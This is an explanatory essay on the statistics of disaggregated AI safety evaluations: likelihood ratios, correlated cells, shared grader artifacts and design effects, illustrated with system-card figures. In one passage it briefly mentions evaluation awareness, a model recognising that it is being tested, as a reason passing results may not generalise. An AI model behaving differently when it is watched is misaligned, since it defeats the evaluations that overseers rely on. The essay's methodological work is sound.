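# Do disaggregated evaluation results give independent evidence for a claim about a model?

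## What is a disaggregated evaluation, and what is it used to claim?

A disaggregated evaluation is a test of an AI system that gives separate results for separate parts of the test, instead of or as well as one overall score. The parts can be groups of users, kinds of request, or settings in which the system runs. Companies that build large language models publish many such breakdowns, mostly in system cards, which are released with a new model and describe how it did in testing. When every row of a table shows a low rate of harmful answers, each row sometimes adds further confirmation of the company's conclusion. Whether it does depends first on what the conclusion is, since people cite the same table for quite different conclusions, and then on how the rows were produced.

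The term comes from research on fairness. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use it for evaluations that assess and report performance "separately for different groups of people", such as groups based on race or gender. They want results split this way because an overall score can hide poor performance on a small group. If 90 of 100 test items come from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong still scores 90%. Results can also be split by factors other than groups of people. Barocas and colleagues note that face-recognition researchers were splitting theirs by pose and lighting in the early 2000s. Developers of language models split theirs by prompt and by setting. This section uses the term in that wider sense. A cell is any single part of a breakdown, and the headline claim is the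 general statement about the model that the evaluation is meant to support.

### Splitting by people, by prompt family and by deployment context

Results can be split by groups of people, such as users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's treatment of teenagers in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in all six. OpenAI built a dedicated set of hard cases for this test, ran it with the protections for teenagers switched on, and cautions that the scores do not estimate how often the problems occur in typical use. The results are therefore not quite a slice of a larger test, and subtracting a teenage score from an adult score would not measure the gap between the two groups.

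An evaluation can include questions about different groups of people without reporting results for each group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, includes a standard bias test with questions about age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. On the questions whose text gives enough information to answer them, the model was right 89.9% of the time. This figure combines all the attributes, so readers can't tell from it whether most of the errors involve just one of them.

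A prompt family is a set of prompts that share a template, a scenario or a source text. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example. Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced harmlessness training run a simulated social-media campaign, under either a voter-suppression scenario or a polarization scenario, which involved inflaming divisions within a country. The median score over eight attempts at the hardest level was 23.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 26.0 for polarization, where a higher score means more capacity for harm. Claude Mythos 5 scored 24.0 and 23.5, so it looks more dangerous than Opus 5 on voter suppression but less dangerous on polarization. Many breakdowns group prompts by topic instead, which is a looser grouping because prompts on one topic need not share any wording.

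A deployment context is the setting in which the model runs, such as a chat window, a coding tool, or an agent with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). Results can differ greatly between contexts. Anthropic sent clearly harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1 in two contexts. Responses were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API (the interface that software developers use) without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The same model weights therefore gave harmful responses at rates of 5.33% and 0.47%, a factor of eleven. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail, so "harmful" includes some fairly mild failures.

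### Four kinds of headline claim

The simplest claim is an average rate, for example that the model gives harmful responses less than 3% of the time. That average depends on how the rates are weighted. Fable 5.1's two rates average 2.9% if half of all requests come through each route, but 4.1% if three quarters come through the API, so the same model could be under or over 3% depending on how people access it. The average also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

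Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluations of what happened to a specific set of people who have already encountered a system from evaluations of what may happen to people in general, and remark that the former are usually easier to design. A tester can find the rate for responses already collected by counting them, though the grader may have made mistakes. A claim about next month's users requires an inference, and the amount of independent evidence matters only for that inference.

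Sometimes the claim covers every cell, for example that no subgroup, prompt family or context has a rate above 3%. A good average gives this claim little support, because a single cell above 3% refutes it. Supporting it requires enough data in each cell, which is hard to get. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) says the standard practice is to compute each group's score and margin of error from that group's data alone, and that the samples quickly become small when groups are combinations of attributes. It proposes a regression method meant to give reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. An even stricter claim covers every attempt. In one test by OpenAI, an attacker gets a fixed number of tries to get past the model's refusals, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on any of them.

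A claim about a lasting disposition goes further, because it covers what the model tends to do even in settings nobody has tried. OpenAI finds Astra "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries", which reads as a statement about the model rather than a list of prompts. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. More responses from the same settings add little support for this kind of claim. For example, measuring Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai more precisely would not have revealed the problem on the API.

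A claim that one model does better than another is in one respect the easiest to support. If both models get the same prompts and grader, a grader that is too harsh lowers both scores and may leave their order intact. But the order can differ between cells. Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless rate than Claude Opus 5 through the API (94.67% against 96.34%) but a higher one on claude.ai (99.53% against 98.54%). It is also easy to compare scores from different versions of a test. Anthropic reported a harmless rate on claude.ai of 98.51% for the older Claude Fable 5 in July and 99.54% for the same model in September, and attributed such differences to routine updates of the evaluation. That shift is as large as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on claude.ai, so a difference between one model's September score and another's July score could reflect changes in the test as much as differences between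 the models.

In practice, people mix these claims. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol compares the two models' dispositions. Part of the support is a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misbehavior. This result compares two averages over one pool of tasks, so it supports the broader claim about dispositions but isn't enough to establish it.

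Barocas and colleagues distinguish between confirmatory and exploratory evaluations, and the distinction applies to all of these claims. A confirmatory evaluation states its hypothesis clearly and accounts for whatever else could affect performance. An exploratory evaluation looks for disparities but does not settle any claims about them. They think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best seen as exploratory. When a breakdown has hundreds of cells, it is easy to look at the results first and choose the headline claim afterwards, and results used to choose a claim this way are not evidence for it.

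### One test or 6,000?

The unit of analysis is whatever an analyst treats as one observation, and most evaluations of language models allow several choices. The simulation on coding tasks can count as 54,000 observations if the unit is the task, or two if it is the model. For the July card, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on twelve election scenarios and ran each one ten times with varying personas and conversation lengths, for 120 conversations. In a test of malicious coding requests, it ran 61 prompts ten times each, which can count as 610 results, 61 prompts or one model. When Anthropic measures political even-handedness, the unit is a pair of prompts from opposite sides of an issue, because a single answer cannot be even-handed on its own.

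Which of these counts is right depends on what the headline claim generalizes over. If the claim is about how the model would handle new conversations in the same twelve scenarios, the number of conversations is the right count. If it is about election requests in general, the number of scenarios matters more, because the next user will bring a new one. If it is about models trained in a certain way, there is only one example, because all the conversations come from the same model.

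In a hypothetical evaluation, a developer writes 40 prompt families of 15 prompts each, for a total of 600 prompts. The developer runs every prompt once in each of 10 deployment contexts, which produces 6,000 responses. Graders find 120 of them (2%) harmful. The headline claim is that the model's harmful-response rate is below 3%.

| Unit of analysis | Number of units | Responses in each |
|---|---|---|
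| Response | 6,000 | 1 |
| Prompt | 600 | 10 |
| One prompt family in one context | 400 | 15 |
| Prompt family | 40 | 150 |
| Deployment context | 10 | 600 |
| Model | 1 | 6,000 |

Has the claim passed one test, 10, 40, 400 or 6,000?

To see what rides on the answer, one needs the standard error. Suppose the developer could write another 600 prompts of the same sort and repeat the whole exercise, again and again. The count of harmful responses would not be 120 every time. It might be 109, then 131. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation, that is, roughly how far an estimate tends to land from the true rate. For a share *p* among *n* independent observations it is

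√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 6,000, the standard error is 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many observations.

A 95% interval runs from about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) below the estimate to the same distance above it. For the invented evaluation, that is 1.65% to 2.35%. The 95% means that if the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Here 3% is more than five standard errors above the estimate, so the headline claim looks very safe. However, the interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for a grader who misses harmful responses or for prompts that are unlike what users send.

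The published margins on real tests also depend on the choice of unit. Anthropic reports appropriate behavior in 91% of 120 election conversations on claude.ai, plus or minus 5 points. The formula gives 5.1 points for 120 independent conversations, so the published margin is about what one would get by counting conversations and ignoring that they come from twelve scenarios.

In the invented evaluation, a context with an average record has 12 harmful responses out of 600. Its standard error is 0.57 points and its interval runs from 0.9% to 3.1%, so no such context would establish the headline claim on its own. A prompt family with an average record has 3 harmful responses out of 150, and the formula is already unreliable at that size, since it puts the lower end of the interval below zero. At the finest level, each cell holds 15 responses. A single harmful one gives a rate of 6.7%, and the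 formula gives a cell with none a standard error of zero, even though its true rate is still uncertain. Since there are only 120 harmful responses in total, at least 280 of the 400 cells must have none. A table of these results would look impressive, but a reader could use hardly any of its rows to tell a true rate of 2% from one of 4%.

The interval for the whole evaluation is therefore narrow only because it pools the cells, and the formula assumes that the responses are independent. Every prompt was run in every context, so a difference between two contexts cannot come from a difference in prompts. Barocas and colleagues give an example of the problem this avoids. A US government test of face recognition found more missed matches for images of Asian people, and the testers noted that the time elapsed between the paired photographs might explain it. But this design also gives some reason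 to doubt that the responses are independent, because all ten contexts use the same 600 prompts. In the extreme case, each prompt gets the same verdict in all ten contexts. The 120 harmful responses then come from just 12 prompts, and the 6,000 responses carry no more information than 600 would. The interval for the whole evaluation widens to 0.9% to 3.1%, and the data no longer rule out a rate of 3%.

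## When do two results count as independent evidence for one claim?

In a real evaluation, the tenth context usually adds some evidence, but less than the first did. Working out how much it adds requires a measure of how strongly a result supports a claim. The standard measure comes from Bayes' rule, which relates confidence in a claim before seeing evidence to confidence after seeing it.

### How likelihood ratios combine

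Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. In odds form the rule is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false),

where P stands for probability and the bar reads "given". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

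Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation sets a pass mark for each deployment context before the test. Every context passes if the headline claim is true, and each has a 1/3 chance of passing if it is false. A pass in one context then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. A more skeptical reader who began at 1 to 4 moves to 3 to 4, or 43%. They still disagree about how likely the claim is, although they agree on how strongly the pass supports it. A test that nearly every model passes, good or bad, has a ratio close to 1, so a pass barely changes either reader's odds.

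When a second context passes as well, the ratio for the two passes together is

[P(first | true) / P(first | false)] × [P(second | true and first) / P(second | false and first)].

This always holds. The second factor is harder to work out because it requires the probability of the second pass given the first. But suppose that once you know whether the claim is true, the first result doesn't help you predict the second. Then the two results are conditionally independent, so the first result drops out of the second factor and the ratios multiply. Two passes give 3 × 3 = 9, and ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

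Conditional independence has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false, because the numerator of the fraction depends on one case and the denominator on the other. If it fails in both cases, the two errors might cancel by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* adds the requirement that the choice of a later test carries no information about earlier results. A developer who adds a tenth context only if the first nine have passed breaks this requirement, because a tenth row reveals nine passes. The reader then has to work through the results in the order they came.

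People often multiply the likelihood ratios of separate results without checking that the results are conditionally independent. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, notes that different pieces of evidence are often combined "in a naive way by assuming conditional independence", and derives bounds on how far off the resulting ratio can be.

### Results that support one claim should be correlated

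Checking whether the cells tend to pass and fail together doesn't show whether they are independent evidence for the claim. If each context is a good test of the claim, whether the claim is true affects the result in every cell, so the results should be correlated.

With the numbers above and a starting probability of 1/2 for the claim, the first context passes with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 67%. After one pass, the claim is 75% probable, so the next context passes with probability 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 83%. The contexts are therefore correlated, although they are conditionally independent by construction and their likelihood ratios multiply exactly. Only correlation that remains once we know whether the claim is true weakens a set of results.

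Philosophers of science know this pattern from work on common causes. In the conditions given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, two events are correlated, neither causes the other, and a third event makes both more probable, but the correlation vanishes once one knows whether the third event happened. The third event then "screens off" the two from each other. Sober (1989), in *Independent Evidence about a Common Cause*, examines the assumptions behind the familiar idea that independent lines of evidence are better than dependent ones for inferring the state of a cause from its effects. An evaluation has the same structure if the truth of the headline claim is the cause and the results in the cells are its effects. But the claim's truth may not screen off the results from each other, since some common causes don't meet the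 conditions, according to the encyclopedia. This can happen when the effects share a second cause. The word "independent" also has several meanings. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence among people's opinions, and argue that the one that applies depends on the causal network in which the opinions form.

Requiring results to be uncorrelated overall is also a mistake, though the Bayesian philosophers of science Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended it. They explained the value of diverse evidence by the correlations among its items. Myrvold (1996), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, calls that approach incomplete because it neglects how the hypothesis helps determine which diversity is relevant.

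Two results that are uncorrelated overall can support a claim less together than separately. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two independent testimonies in a criminal trial are not necessarily more trustworthy than one. The invented numbers below show how this can happen with two contexts, using 100 models for which the claim is true and 100 for which it is false.

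| Result | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Both contexts pass | 20 | 30 |
| Only the first passes | 40 | 10 |
| Only the second passes | 40 | 10 |
| Neither passes | 0 | 50 |

Across all 200 models, each of the four outcomes occurs 50 times, so a pass in one context doesn't change the probability of a pass in the other. A pass in either context alone supports the claim, with a ratio of 60/40 = 1.5, but two passes count against it, with a ratio of 20/30 = 0.67. This reversal requires rather unusual numbers, and screening off prevents it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that if the crime screens off two testimonies from each other, together they raise the probability of guilt more than one could alone. They add that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so two results with some leftover correlation may still be better than one.

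### Why the likelihood ratio is the right measure

The likelihood ratio is one of several measures of support. Others take the probability of the claim after the result and either subtract the probability before it or divide by that probability. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson (2001) takes some of his requirements for an account of independent evidence from the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce. A large class of measures meets the requirements from Peirce, but Fitelson argues that further natural constraints rule out all but a very small class.

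If two results are conditionally independent, it is natural to require that the second count for as much after the first as it would have alone. Suppose again that each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and that the reader starts at 50%. The first pass raises the probability to 75% and the second raises it to 90%. Measured by subtraction, the passes add 25 and 15 points; measured by division, they multiply the probability by 1.5 and 1.2. Both methods make the second pass look weaker, although only the starting probability has changed. The likelihood ratio is 3 each time. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) compare these three measures on another problem and say that Fitelson's earlier work found strong grounds to prefer the likelihood ratio.

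If support is measured as the increase in a claim's probability, each successive cell in a long table soon adds very little, even when the cells are perfectly independent. After nine passes, the tenth can add only about three thousandths of a percentage point, because the probability is already so close to 100%. A reader using this measure could not tell whether the tenth cell added little because it overlapped with the others or because little doubt remained. The likelihood ratio distinguishes the two cases, because it falls from one cell to the next only if the cells overlap.

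### A shared artifact puts a ceiling on the evidence

Now suppose the contexts share a flaw. As before, every cell passes if the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is a 5% chance that some artifact of the test makes every cell pass regardless, for instance because the grader overlooks the kind of harm that this model does. Otherwise each cell passes independently with probability 1/3. The likelihood ratio after *k* passes in *k* cells is

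1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1/3)*ᵏ*).

| Cells, all passing | Ratio with the artifact | Ratio without it | Chance that the last cell passes if the claim is false and all earlier cells passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 37% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 9 | 42% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 27 | 55% |
| 5 | 18.5 | 243 | 87% |
| 10 | 20.0 | 59,049 | 99.9% |

The artifact hardly matters at first. It lowers the ratio for one pass from 3 to 2.7, and a reader comparing the first two cells would see little sign of a problem. But if the claim is false, each further pass makes the artifact a more likely explanation for the results. After nine passes, a tenth is almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it adds almost no evidence. A reader who started at even odds ends at 95%, whereas multiplying ten ratios of 3 would have given 99.998%.

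No number of cells can raise the ratio above 1/p, where p is the probability of the shared artifact if the claim is false. This is because the chance that every cell passes is at most 1 if the claim is true and at least p if it is false. The ceiling is 100 when p is 1%, 20 when p is 5%, and 5 when p is 20%. A table of passes looks the same with or without the artifact, so p has to be estimated another way, such as by checking the grader against examples known to be harmful.

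Such a check can strengthen the evidence more than any amount of further testing. If it lowers the probability of the artifact from 5% to 1%, three cells give a ratio of 21, more than ten thousand cells could give at 5%.

In 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos that seemed to have traveled faster than light. The physicists later traced the result mainly to a badly connected fiber-optic cable. The cable shifted the measurements in the same direction, so timing more neutrinos with the same faulty connection could not have exposed the error. Claveau (2013) cites a second experiment, ICARUS, as a source of evidence partly independent of OPERA's.

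Results from different cells are not independent evidence just because the cells differ. *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, by Stegenga and Menon, separates "ontic" independence, where lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, from probabilistic independence. It argues that ontic independence is not enough to justify an argument from agreement, though many people assume it is. For example, a model can pass in ten deployment contexts with different system prompts, tools and users because the same lenient grader scored them all.

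### When a perfect record is worse than a failure

The calculation so far assumes that every context passes if the claim is true, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. The headline claim in the invented evaluation is about an average, so one context can fail by chance even if the claim is true. Suppose instead that each cell passes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true, and that the artifact is present with probability 0.05 whether the claim is true or false.

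The ratio for an unbroken run of passes now climbs to 14.6 after six cells, then falls to 12.4 after ten and 2.5 after fifty. Without the artifact, a good model would normally fail two or three of fifty tests, so a longer record with no failures increasingly suggests the artifact, which is equally probable whether or not the model is good.

Changing one of ten passes to a failure raises the ratio from 12.4 to about 930. The failure counts against the model in one context, but it also rules out the artifact, so the other nine passes count at full strength. A real artifact might hide most failures and let an occasional one through, in which case one failure would be much weaker evidence that the artifact is absent. Still, a table with a few poor cells can be better evidence for a claim about the average than a table with none, though it doesn't support a claim about every cell.

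### A claim can be false in many ways

Even without an artifact, cells are rarely conditionally independent, because "the claim is false" usually covers many possibilities. If the harmful-response rate is not below 3%, it could be 4% or 20%. Each result is then evidence about what the rate is, and so about the other results.

The effect is easy to calculate for the smallest cells of the invented evaluation, which have 15 responses each. A cell is clean if none of its responses is harmful. If responses are independent at any given true rate of harm, the probability that a cell is clean is 0.98¹⁵ = 74% at a rate of 2%, 54% at 4%, and 3.5% at 20%. Suppose the rate is 2% if the claim is true, and equally likely to be 4% or 20% if it is false.

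The first clean cell has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 / 0.29 = 2.6, where 0.29 is the average of the two false cases. The second multiplies the ratio by only 1.44 and the third by 1.37. These gains are smaller because the first cell nearly eliminates the rate of 20%, leaving mainly 2% and 4% to distinguish. A clean cell is only 1.36 times as probable at 2% as at 4%. After ten clean cells the ratio is 44, whereas raising the first cell's ratio to the tenth power would give about 12,000.

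Statisticians call results like these exchangeable. The probability of a record depends only on how many cells are clean, not on which ones, but the results are not independent. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that any infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and failures behaves as if someone had first drawn an unknown rate and then generated independent results at that rate. The results are therefore independent once the rate is known, but knowing only that the claim is false isn't enough.

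The shared artifact is an extreme case of the same effect. If the claim was false, the artifact could be present or absent, and if it was present, passes were certain. In both examples, the early cells eliminate the possibilities that fit the record badly. After that, each new cell adds only as much evidence as it provides against the false possibility that fits best. At 4%, that is a factor of 1.36 per clean cell, so the evidence keeps growing without limit, though far more slowly than it did with the first cell. With the artifact, the factor is 1, so further clean cells add no evidence.

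The result also depends on how much weight a reader gives to each way the claim could be false. If the 20% rate accounts for 90% of the false cases instead of half, the first clean cell has a ratio of 8.6, and ten clean cells reach 220 instead of 44. Two readers can agree on every number in the table and on how the test works, yet disagree about how strongly it supports the claim, because one thinks a bad model would probably be very bad and the other thinks it would be only slightly over the limit.

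## How much evidence is lost when test items come in related groups?

The calculations so far assumed that responses are independent once the harm rate is fixed. Prompts from the same family break that assumption. If a model gives harmful advice in one version of a scenario, it will probably do so in some of the other fourteen versions too, whatever its overall rate. Later responses from a family therefore add less evidence than the first, and survey statisticians have a simple formula for how much less.

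### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has *k* families with *m* responses each, so *n* = *km* responses in all. Each response scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and σ² is the variance of a single score. Scores from different families are uncorrelated, while any two scores from the same family have correlation ρ. This correlation, called the intraclass correlation, equals the share of σ² that lies between families.

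The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. A family contributes *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of its total is

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Adding up the *k* families and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score:

(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the responses were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so grouping loses no evidence, and *m* when ρ is 1, so each family counts as a single response.

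In the invented evaluation, each of the 40 families has 150 responses. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.1 = 15.9, so the 6,000 responses give about as much information as 377 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.72 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 1.65–2.35% to about 0.6–3.4%. The data no longer establish that the rate is below 3%. That claim needs only an upper limit, which is a slightly easier test, but the one-sided 95% limit is still 3.2%.

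A correlation of 0.1 is small, but it matters because it is multiplied by 149 in the design effect. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives an example from economics, a regression of earnings on characteristics of US states. The data covered 18,946 people in 49 states, about 387 per state, and the correlation within states was only 0.032. The design effect was still 13.3, which made the correct standard errors 3.7 times as large as the usual ones.

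When harm is rare, a ρ of 0.1 also implies quite large differences between families. For example, ρ would be roughly 0.1 if 7 of the 40 families had a harm rate of 11% and the other 33 had a rate of zero. The average would still be 2%, but it depends heavily on how many families with the 11% rate the developer happened to write. A second developer writing 40 similar families might easily include four of these, or ten.

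Writing more prompts for the same families adds less and less evidence. With *k* families, *m* prompts per family and a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, the effective sample size is *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], which approaches *k*/ρ as *m* grows. With 40 families and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size stays below 400 however many prompts each family has.

| Responses per family | Total responses | Effective sample size |
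|---|---|---|
| 15 | 600 | 250 |
| 150 | 6,000 | 377 |
| 300 | 12,000 | 388 |
| 1,500 | 60,000 | 398 |

To bring the upper end of the interval below 3% at an observed rate of 2%, the developer would need an effective size of about 750. It can't reach that with 40 families, however many responses it collects. But spreading the original 6,000 responses over 100 families, with 60 responses each, would give an effective size of 870 and an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%.

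### Ten contexts limit the evidence more than forty families do

That calculation treats families as the only grouping. The responses also fall into ten deployment contexts, and a system prompt that makes the model more careful will lower the rate for every family at once. Suppose 10% of the variation in scores lies between families, 5% lies between contexts, and the remaining 85% is specific to each response. Each part of the variance shrinks only with the number of units that it belongs to, so the variance of the average, as a multiple of σ², is

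0.10/40 + 0.05/10 + 0.85/6,000 = 0.00250 + 0.00500 + 0.00014 = 0.00764.

The effective sample size is 1/0.00764, or about 131. The interval's upper end is now 4.4%, and its lower end is below zero, a sign that the symmetric formula is unreliable here. Contexts account for half as much of the variation as families do, but there are only ten contexts, so they cause about 65% of the uncertainty in the average, compared with 2% from the 6,000 individual responses.

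A 5% share isn't unreasonably high. Anthropic's two harmful-response rates for Fable 5.1, 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, suggest that about 4% of the variation is between contexts, although two contexts are a poor basis for such an estimate.

The next table compares several ways of changing the test, with the same three shares of variation.

| Design | Responses | Effective sample size |
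|---|---|---|
| Original: 40 families of 15 prompts, all in 10 contexts | 6,000 | 131 |
| Twice as many prompts per family | 12,000 | 132 |
| Twice as many families | 12,000 | 158 |
| Twice as many contexts | 12,000 | 197 |
| 100 families of 15 prompts, each prompt in 4 of 60 contexts | 6,000 | 506 |

Doubling the prompts in each family doubles the cost of running the evaluation but adds only one effective response. The last design costs no more to run than the original and gives almost four times as many effective responses, but it requires writing 60 more families and setting up 50 more contexts. It also makes contexts harder to compare, because they no longer share the same prompts. Even this design doesn't quite establish the headline claim, because its interval ends at 3.2%.

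All of this assumes that the families and contexts are samples from some larger set. Whether they are depends on the design of the test and on the headline claim, and correlations in the data don't settle it. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make the corresponding point about economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* Economists usually justify adjusting standard errors for groups by saying that outcomes within a group are correlated. Abadie and colleagues object that this makes it hard to explain why one shouldn't adjust for groups in a randomized experiment. In their view, whether to adjust depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatment.

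In the invented evaluation, the developer can drop the term for contexts if the product will only ever run in those ten and the claim covers only those ten in equal proportions. The effective size then returns to about 380. If the claim also covered only those 40 families, the grouping would not reduce the effective size. But a claim that narrow would be of little interest to anyone whose requests fall outside those families.

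Ratings are also related when the same person grades several items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models using datasets of human safety and toxicity ratings. In one dataset, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. An analysis that kept the batches together needed 2,500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy, compared with 500 for an analysis that treated the data as if each comment had its own raters.

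Using a single judge model to grade everything is the worst case, because no other graders average out its biases. If 1% of the variation in the invented evaluation came from differences between possible graders and the developer used only one, the grader term would be 0.01/1, larger than all the other terms combined, and the effective sample size would fall to 57.

### Running the same prompt again

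The easiest way to get more responses is to send the same prompt several times. The responses can differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic (not Douglas Miller, Cameron's coauthor) splits the variance of an average score into two parts, one from which questions ended up in the test and one from chance in the model's answers to them. Asking each question *K* times divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first unchanged.

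In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a score, and chance in the answers contributes 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller adds that an analyst must average the repeats for each question and compute the standard error from those averages, because pooling all the answers treats repeats as independent draws.

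Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, unless the model will run that way in use. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. For true-or-false questions of the same evenly spread difficulty, each answer is then always right or always wrong, and the variance from the choice of questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per question stays the same, but asking each question several times no longer reduces any of it.

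Estimates from actual tests also suggest that additional repeats soon add little. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, reviews earlier work on how to spend a fixed testing budget. In a statistical model fitted by the researcher Žatuchin, going from 1 repeat to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things being measured, only from 0.347 to 0.365. *GYROval* also describes PromptEval, which spreads the budget over many prompt templates. PromptEval recovered the range of scores across 100 templates of a standard knowledge test using the testing budget of two ordinary evaluations.

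Repeats can also reveal behavior that the model shows only occasionally and that a single answer can conceal, which is why some researchers cited by Didenko and colleagues argue for them. But for estimating the average rate, a new family is nearly always more useful than another run of an old one.

### Measuring the loss in real tests

So far ρ has been an assumption. An analyst with the individual scores doesn't need to assume it, because the scores show how much families differ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

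SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses *i* and *j* from the same group. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products cancel and the standard error stays near SE₀.

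The formula is easy to apply by hand to the invented evaluation, because it nearly reduces to a sum over families. Each family would have 3 harmful responses if all were alike. If instead six families had 17, one had 18 and the other 33 had none, the squared differences from 3 would add up to 6 × 196 + 225 + 33 × 9 = 1,698. The square root is 41.2, and dividing it by 6,000 gives a standard error of 0.69 points. This is close to the 0.72 that came from assuming ρ = 0.1, and nearly four times the ordinary standard error of 0.18.

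Miller ran both calculations for Anthropic models' scores on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same grade-school mathematics questions in several languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's ratios and question counts.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
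|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. This is partly because its groups are larger, averaging 16 questions per passage against 3 for RACE-H, and partly because the answers within a group are more alike. Solving the design-effect formula for ρ gives about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The DROP figure is probably too high, since groups of unequal size raise the design effect further at any given ρ (Cameron and Miller).

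MGSM is the closest of the three to a disaggregated evaluation, because it has the same 250 questions in each of ten languages and people naturally report its results by language. Its 2,500 items provide about as much evidence as 700 independent questions, so the ten language rows in a table estimate the average about as precisely as 2.8 rows of unrelated questions would. The translations add evidence, since 700 is well above 250, but treating the ten rows as ten independent confirmations overcounts it.

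A large sample doesn't fix the error caused by ignoring the groups. *Mind Your Units*, a post about online experiments on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, simulated data with 50,000 groups averaging only 2.2 observations each. When the analysis ignored the groups, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. The post fixed this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the data, recomputes the result each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

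Grouped questions weaken comparisons between models less. If two models answer the same questions, whatever makes a family hard tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect. When the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have if the models answered separate questions. Miller recommends analyzing these question-by-question differences and gives a version of the clustered formula for them. This is another reason why the claim that one model does better than another is the easiest to support of the headline claims in the first section.

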